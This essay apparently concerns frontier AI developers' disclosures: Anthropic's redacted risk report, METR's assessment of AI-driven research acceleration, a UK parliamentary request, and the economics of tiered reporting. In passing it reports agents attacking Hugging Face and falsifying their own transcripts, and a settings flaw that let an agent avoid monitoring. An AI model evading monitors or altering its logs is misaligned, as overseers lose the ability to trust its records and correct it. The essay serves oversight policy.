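The public sentence was probably true as a statement of Anthropic's best estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But nobody could be sure that the true value was below 2, since the gap is much smaller than the uncertainty in any such measurement, and Anthropic evidently wasn't sure. METR later gave a similar estimate a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic's estimate was about that uncertain, the chance that the true value was above 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so it would presumably have put the chance lower, but "plausible" doesn't suggest a remote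 possibility.

A reader would have come away with a different picture, because someone who believes that a figure is 1.97, give or take a lot, would normally call it "about 2". By scalar implicature, a reader who is told only that it is below 2 will assume that "about 2" would have been wrong, and may guess something like 1.5. The reader also can't tell from the flat "not yet" that Anthropic might already have passed the mark. If a builder tells a customer that a job will cost less than $20,000, when his estimate is $19,700 and he thinks it could easily go over, the customer has heard his best guess but doesn't know to keep some money in reserve. In this respect the sentence resembles a half-truth, although readers could at least tell from "not yet" that Anthropic was heading toward 2.

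Some readers may also have misunderstood what the 2 referred to. Cotra points out that if AI doubles the overall pace of progress, it must speed up the researchers themselves by much more. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total means four units, so if computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, up from one.

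Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so tripling their speed wouldn't triple the rate at which they find better methods. In Cotra's simple model, the increase in their speed has to be the square of the increase in results, so tripling results requires them to work nine times as fast. Her range for the speed-up is four to nine, and she raises her guess to about ten because good ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. This estimate is very uncertain, but by November Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a speed-up of about 12 from using internal models. A reader told in August that AI was not yet speeding up research by a factor of 2 could easily have concluded that the staff were getting less than twice as much done, which was probably far too low.

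### Could the detail have changed a decision?

The wording of Anthropic's public report probably doesn't matter to someone deciding whether the July models were safe enough to use. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from those models were low. METR had seen the private version and a great deal of other evidence, so its conclusion didn't depend on the public wording.

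But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A warning threshold is meant to prompt people to act before the risk becomes high, so crossing it matters even when the risk is low. A regulator who believed the figure was 1.5 might reasonably wait for the next risk report, which could be six months away, but one who knew it was just below 2, and possibly above, would have reason to ask Anthropic at once what it planned to do.

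Some evidence suggests that the detail would have surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research scientist who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in this assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. She called the November findings the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, and thought that anyone who was had made an earlier mistake. He may be right, since Anthropic had published other clues, but readers shouldn't have to piece clues together to learn that a company may have crossed its own threshold.

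Anthropic has a reasonable defense. Its central estimate was below the threshold of 2, and it thought even that estimate was probably too high. METR's later estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyzed the data, and the figure fell to 1.4 when it included models from every developer. METR also thought factors other than AI had contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If Anthropic had announced in August that it had reached 2, it might well have been wrong.

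Readers also know most of what they do about the discrepancy because Anthropic let METR read the private version. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a separate commentary on the August document, credits the company with revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to disclose, provided it isn't silently leaving out the worst of it.

This defense explains why Anthropic didn't write "2", but not why it left out its doubts. Writing "Our best estimate is just below 2, and it is probably too high, but we may already have passed 2" would have added one line. That probably wouldn't have helped a competitor much more than the published sentence did, and in November Anthropic allowed METR to publish an estimate of 1.9.

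Cotra reports that in early November, Anthropic stated in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

### The redacted evidence

METR's second review was part of a much larger project. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the project ran from August 12 to October 29, took up the time of roughly 2.5 full-time METR staff, and included interviews with about 15 Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyze data.

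Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes data on each stage of training, test scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. But METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

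Readers can examine more of the evidence for the first of these three conclusions than for the other two. For the first, METR published an estimate of 1.9 based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR also showed how the estimate changes under other assumptions. Cotra writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the second conclusion, and according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of the various bottlenecks for the third.

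Suppose the pace is 1.9 times what it was, and AI caused 80% of the increase. On a simple calculation, AI alone would have brought the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which is below 2. Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold may therefore depend on how much of the acceleration AI caused, and on whether the policy counts only that part. The public can't follow METR's reasoning on these questions.

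Anthropic said it redacted the confidential details because they "could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, particularly for a company that has called on the industry to slow down. A list of the methods that sped up Anthropic's research would also help anyone trying to catch up. But the more directly a piece of evidence explains why AI research is accelerating, the more useful it is likely to be to a competitor. A rule that removes whatever could help competitors will therefore tend to remove the best evidence first.

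In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) had said it redacted text either because the text would increase the risk of misuse or because publishing it would give away more commercial secrets than the benefit to the public could justify. The explanation that METR quoted in November mentions only the harm from disclosure, not the benefit to the public.

### How METR reports redactions

METR publishes a statement with each of these reviews about whether the developer removed anything and whether the removals mattered. This practice began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when Anthropic asked METR to comment on the redactions in its own report. METR had both the redacted and unredacted versions. It assessed how much Anthropic had removed, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were sound, whether Anthropic had fairly weighed them against the public's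 interest, and whether any removal was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions small and justified. Only two were material to its assessment: an estimate of the increase in effective computing power from an earlier model to Opus 4, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic summarize what it had removed. Anthropic then added some details to the public report about how the models differed, and disclosed that it had shared the estimate with METR, though it still didn't publish the estimate.

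Most of METR's later statements were short. In May, METR had no redactions to comment on, but it noted that Anthropic's argument relied heavily on unpublished evidence and that METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic should have published that evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted in the text.

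In its November statement, METR wrote that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and explained that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. Anthropic had given METR more access than for any earlier review, so there was also far more to redact.

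A statement like this can't replace the missing evidence, but without it, a skeptic who saw the published figure of 1.4 for all developers might conclude that METR had overreached. The statement tells the skeptic that METR had other grounds. Mowshowitz goes further and takes METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than it was allowed to make. That may be so, but METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. The missing evidence may be more informative than the published evidence without all supporting the same conclusion.

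The statement is also useful because it covers more than blacked-out text. The public can see where a developer's report has been redacted, but only someone who has read both versions can tell them whether the missing words would qualify the adjacent sentence.

### The parliamentary committee

Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on November 27. He asked the company to provide the unredacted assessment by December 4 or justify each redaction.

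Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. Pip White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered the findings serious. She said the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, so Anthropic could not provide the full version or the omitted information. She added, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

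Byrne had asked for the redactions to be explained individually, but the letter gave one general reason for all of them. Anthropic could argue that a detailed justification would reveal too much, and METR had the same difficulty describing some of the redactions. But Anthropic could probably have sorted them into broad groups, such as training methods, computing power and forecasts, and given a reason for each group.

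Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a copy in confidence. He accepted there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of a publication, but argued that Anthropic could still show it privately to a committee that has to scrutinize developments in AI. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

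Byrne's argument is the stronger one so far. White warned that other developers would learn from the material, which would follow from publication but not necessarily from a confidential reading. Anthropic had already shown the same evidence to METR on confidential terms. It may have good reasons to trust METR's handful of researchers more than a committee of politicians and their staff, but White's letter didn't give any. Byrne set a new deadline of December 11.

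## What developers withhold, and who could see it

The British committee knows that Anthropic has the evidence it is asking for, but most missing facts are harder to spot. The table lists seven kinds of fact that a regulator may need, the rules that call for each, and a case in which that kind of fact was missing.

| Fact | Law or document that requires it | Case in which it was missing |
|---|---|---|
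| Internal use of unreleased models | Confidential risk summaries in California and, from 2027, New York | Anthropic's August risk report, whose public version left out the company's doubts about how much AI was speeding up its research |
| Failed or abandoned tests | EU Code of Practice, if relevant to systemic risk; California, if a large developer's framework calls for the test | Hard to show, because published documents seldom list the tests a developer dropped |
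| Effort to draw out a model's abilities | EU Code; STREAM, a voluntary standard | Reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of which fully described how testers had set up the model |
| Safeguard failures | EU Code, in the final incident report | Medicare break-in, where the public still doesn't know why OpenAI's monitoring missed it in June |
| Near misses | EU Code, in the final incident report; voluntary practices from US agencies | OpenAI's first notice on Hugging Face, which left out the earlier warnings |
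| Raw logs | EU AI Office, on request; auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Hugging Face investigation, where the outside team's early transcripts covered about 30% of the activity |
| Content of redactions | EU Code, which gives the AI Office a nearly unredacted report; auditors in Illinois from 2028 | METR's November assessment of Anthropic |

In most of these cases, the developer published an outcome but not how it came about. For example, readers learned that agents had attacked Hugging Face but not that staff had seen warnings, and they saw a model's test scores but not how hard the testers had tried. Reporting duties, such as the EU's incident deadlines and California's clause on deceptive models, also tend to depend on what the developer notices or decides.

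The cases differ mainly in what the company knew. OpenAI didn't learn of the Medicare break-in until weeks later. Anthropic knew about its doubts in August but left them out of its report, and in November it said openly that it was withholding evidence. Better monitoring would have helped in the Medicare case, a fuller sentence would have helped in the August report, and a confidential reading of the evidence would have helped in November.

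Someone who reads only the published document often can't tell whether the developer withheld information or didn't have it. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, includes an early example. Meta broke down the training data of its first LLaMA model by source, with 67% from a single web collection, but described the data for Llama 2 only as a new mix of public sources. NTIA concluded that such differences make it hard to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns".

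### Why silence doesn't correct itself

According to a well-known argument, disclosure should not need a law. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that a skeptical reader can force companies to disclose by treating silence as bad news.

Suppose three developers sell chatbots to hospitals, and their filters block 90%, 60% and 30% of dangerous requests. Each developer knows its own figure and can prove it or stay silent, but can't lie. The hospitals know the three figures but not which developer each belongs to.

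If all three stay silent, the hospital expects 60% from each. The good developer can do better by publishing its 90%. The hospital then knows that a silent developer is either middling or bad, and expects 45%, so the middling developer publishes its 60%. Only the bad developer is still silent, so the hospital can infer that its figure is 30%, and the developer gains nothing by hiding it. Economists call this unraveling.

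The argument depends on the hospital knowing that each developer has run the test. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that without this knowledge, a developer can hide a bad result by staying silent, because it might have no result to publish. Suppose each developer has a 50% chance of having a result. There are then six equally likely situations, since a developer can be good, middling or bad and can have tested its filter or not. Good and middling developers with results publish them. A developer is silent in the other four situations: the three in which it has no result, where the average is 60%, and the one in which it is bad and hides its 30%. The hospital's best estimate for a silent developer is therefore 52.5%.

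The bad developer now does much better by staying silent than by publishing. Some of the harm falls on honest developers that haven't tested, because the hospital lowers its estimate for them from 60% to 52.5%. Even if the hospital is 90% sure that a developer has a result, its estimate after silence is 37.5%, so the bad developer still prefers to hide its result. A real hospital usually knows much less about which tests a developer has run, and probably wouldn't think to ask about a test in Portuguese.

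Unraveling also stops if disclosure harms the developer, a case Robert Verrecchia analyzed in 1983. Suppose everyone knows that all three developers have results, but a developer loses the equivalent of 20 percentage points by publishing, perhaps because competitors learn from it. The good developer still publishes, since 90 minus 20 is 70. The middling one stays silent, because publishing would leave it with 40 and staying silent alongside the bad one gets it 45, so the hospital can no longer tell those two apart. If the loss were 35 points, even the good developer would stay silent.

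A company's silence doesn't always mean it has bad news. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) argues that a company may stay silent because it doesn't know what its audience wants. It cites a study in which restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings didn't display them, while those with fairly good ratings did, to stand out from worse restaurants. An AI developer has a similar problem with a high score on a hacking test, which might impress a customer but alarm a regulator.

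Real refusals are therefore hard to interpret. A company can have many reasons to refuse a test, some of them innocent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, September 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. On the strict 1981 argument, everyone should have assumed the worst about that model, but the refusal alone doesn't show Anthropic's reason.

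As an easy partial remedy suggested by the theory, a regulator could require developers to state whether they have each kind of fact in the table, even if they keep the contents confidential. A hospital should draw quite different conclusions from "We have not tested the filter in Portuguese" and "We have tested it and are withholding the result." Under this rule, a developer that wanted to hide the existence of a result would have to lie, which is riskier than staying silent and usually easier to punish.

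If "we haven't tested" is an acceptable answer under this remedy, a developer that expects a bad result has a reason not to run the test. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a duty to disclose safety results could deter some developers from testing rigorously. For the most important dangers, the rule has to require developers to run the tests as well as disclose the results.

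### The reasons for withholding

Developers have trade secrets worth protecting. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that the share of computing power a company gives to internal models could reveal its research strategy. Naming a model's family could alert competitors to a new training run well before release. They suggest telling regulators first and publishing after a short delay, or publishing a summary figure in place of the details. Incident reports rarely have to include such secrets. Kolt and colleagues note that a report can describe what the model did without describing its architecture or training.

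Security is a stronger reason to withhold information, but often a temporary one. METR once found that changing a single setting in Anthropic's systems made monitoring software mislabel an agent's activity, so the agent could avoid monitoring. Publishing this before Anthropic fixed the flaw would have been reckless, but afterward other developers could use it to check their own systems. Security also doesn't apply equally to all information. Charnock and colleagues distinguish the methods that shape a model's behavior in training, whose disclosure generally reveals no particular weakness, from the safeguards that catch violations, whose disclosure may.

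Confidential sharing has its own security risks. METR (2026) disclosed in *Update on Security at METR* that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models in March 2026. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. Still, a developer could reasonably ask evaluators to read its most sensitive files on its own premises.

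The risk of misuse is hardest to deal with when a dangerous fact is also the most useful one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the risk of helping malicious actors as one reason the company can't publish everything relevant to safety. The filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests in English blocks only 60% in Portuguese. The Portuguese figure should stop an official from approving the chatbot, but if it were published, an attacker would know which language to use. The official needs the figure immediately, and so does a company about to offer the chatbot in Brazil. The public can wait until the developer has fixed the filter or withdrawn the chatbot from Portuguese users, but the case for secrecy weakens the longer the developer does neither.

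Disclosure could also help competitors go faster. Unlike the loss of trade secrets, this could harm everyone if AI is already advancing too quickly. Charnock and colleagues think that news of a large shift of computing power toward internal research could push other companies to do the same. This concern is a much better reason to withhold how a company sped up its research than to withhold the size of the speedup. Withholding information for this reason also serves the company's commercial interests, so the company shouldn't be the only judge of what the concern covers.

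Lawyers worry about liability, with some justification. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a federal court's order that the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. If outside assessments are voluntary, a developer that invites evaluators in may create evidence against itself, while a more secretive competitor creates none. The paper concludes that these are largely risks developers "will have to incur", because the purpose of an assessment is to find problems. Making assessments compulsory would at least remove the competitor's advantage. Kolt and colleagues would protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme, much like the safe harbor GovAI recommends.

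The last common reason for withholding details is that too much detail overwhelms the reader. This is a good argument against putting everything in one 300-page document, but it hardly justifies withholding details from someone who wants them. NTIA therefore recommends describing each system at several levels of depth.

### Different versions for different readers

Most of the replies amount to giving different people different versions. Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proposed an early scheme of this kind. Developers would give information about how they build and use their models only to governments. They would share information about risks, incidents, near misses and safeguards with governments, other developers and independent experts. A developer would receive other companies' safety information only if it contributed its own. Reports to other companies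 could leave out the developer's name, but governments would normally see it.

The two categories overlap. A new method of making a model follow instructions is a safeguard, but it also makes the model more useful, so its owner could argue that competitors shouldn't see the method. The scheme also leaves out hospitals and their patients, who would benefit only if governments or experts acted on what they learned.

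Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues apply the same idea to models that companies use internally. They want a general public report and a more detailed confidential one for regulators or evaluators, at least every 90 days and whenever the use changes significantly. They would prioritize four things: the bad behavior the developer watches for and how it would respond, how far internal models are ahead of public ones, the safeguards on the internal models, and the share of changes to the training system that a human expert reviews. The last is a particularly good choice because it is a single number that an auditor could check.

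A similar division could cover all seven kinds of fact.

| Fact | Public version | Confidential version for regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of unreleased models | Kinds of task, and how far the models are ahead of released ones | Permissions, safeguards and share of work that people review |
| Failed or abandoned tests | Number, subject and reason for stopping | Full results |
| Effort to draw out abilities | Time spent and number of attempts | Prompts, tools and settings |
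| Safeguard failures | Description after the repair | Full details at once |
| Near misses | Counts by type, with a few examples | Individual reports of the worst |
| Raw logs | Period covered and how long the developer keeps them | Access on request |
| Content of redactions | Kind of material, reason, and whether it affects the conclusions | Full text |

Having two versions of a report creates a new risk that they may not match. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues accept that outsiders would find such reports hard to verify, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because the reports leave a written record. This seems optimistic, since the two versions of Anthropic's August report differed on an important point, and the public learned of it only because METR had read both. Someone should routinely compare the versions and announce any difference that would change a reader's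 conclusion.

Governments also differ in how well they can handle confidential reports. According to Kolt and colleagues, a recipient must be able to keep secrets, understand the material, act on it, and stay independent. Byrne's committee is independent of Anthropic, but it may lack the technical staff to interpret METR's evidence. The UK AI Security Institute could read the evidence and advise the committee. In her letter refusing the committee's request, White wrote that Anthropic greatly values its work with the Institute. The company would therefore find it awkward to argue that the Institute can't be trusted.

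Giving confidential reports to legislators is not unusual. California's SB 53 lets state officials pass such reports to the state legislature, the governor or the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. In Britain, it isn't clear what developers have to report. In a September letter (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, asked the government what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

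### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator inside the company can look for facts that no report mentions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that most outside assessments still relied on public information and products. Where evaluators did see private material, the developer could substantially influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what they published. In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" so that evaluators could understand its systems about as well as the company does.

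The paper on embedded assessments sets out terms for such access. Evaluators would see what the company's own risk assessors see, and the company would have to give a reason for refusing any request. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers if a redaction affected the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also suggest precautions against leaks, such as company-owned computers and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. They argue that evaluators under strict enough rules could, in some respects, pose less risk to trade secrets than employees, who may be free to leave for a competitor at once.

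They also suggest that a contract could let a developer withdraw from an assessment before the evaluator publishes, which would undo much of the benefit. If developers withdraw mainly when the findings are bad, readers will see mostly good assessments, as with the three published tests out of ten. The contract should at least let the evaluator announce that an assessment began and that the developer ended it.

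Cotra (2026) raises a deeper objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, although she works at METR. She doubts the field is ready for auditing, because it has no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. An accountant who checks a company's books in private can apply standards that other accountants accept, but an AI evaluator often has to rely on judgment, as METR did with the material Anthropic redacted. Nobody can criticize that judgment without seeing the evidence.

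Private access is still useful despite her objection, because an evaluator can establish how many tests a developer ran, or whether its monitoring works, without any new theory. But one team's private reading can't settle a dispute over what the evidence means. In that case, the developer should publish as much as it safely can and show the rest to several teams that are likely to disagree.

### Redactions, originals and employees

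Describing a redaction, unlike staying silent, tells readers that the developer has the information, which removes the doubt in Dye's argument. Readers still can't tell whether the developer is hiding bad news or avoiding real harm from disclosure, so they also need a statement like METR's. Descriptions of redactions won't reveal tests that the developer never mentioned.

An investigator needs the originals for that. Developers can keep full documents and logs with little loss of secrecy, because nobody has to read the files unless a dispute arises. A rule requiring them to do so may also make them more careful about what they publish. But the rule achieves little if no authority can demand the files, which is the weakness of California's version. The logs also have to be hard to alter, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified parts of their own transcripts. A developer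 could guard against later changes by sending a regulator a digital fingerprint of each log every day. This short code, computed from the file, reveals nothing useful about the contents, but any change to the file would produce a different code.

Employees may know facts that no document or log records. Charnock, Williams and colleagues expect some of them to tell an on-site evaluator things they haven't raised with management, although others may become more guarded when an outsider is present. The anonymous internal channel that California requires may not help if the managers who receive a complaint about a dropped test are the ones who decided to drop it, so employees also need a regulator or evaluator they can approach directly. They need clear rules too, because an engineer who knows about seven unreported tests can't say with confidence that the company broke the law unless the law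 required it to report them.
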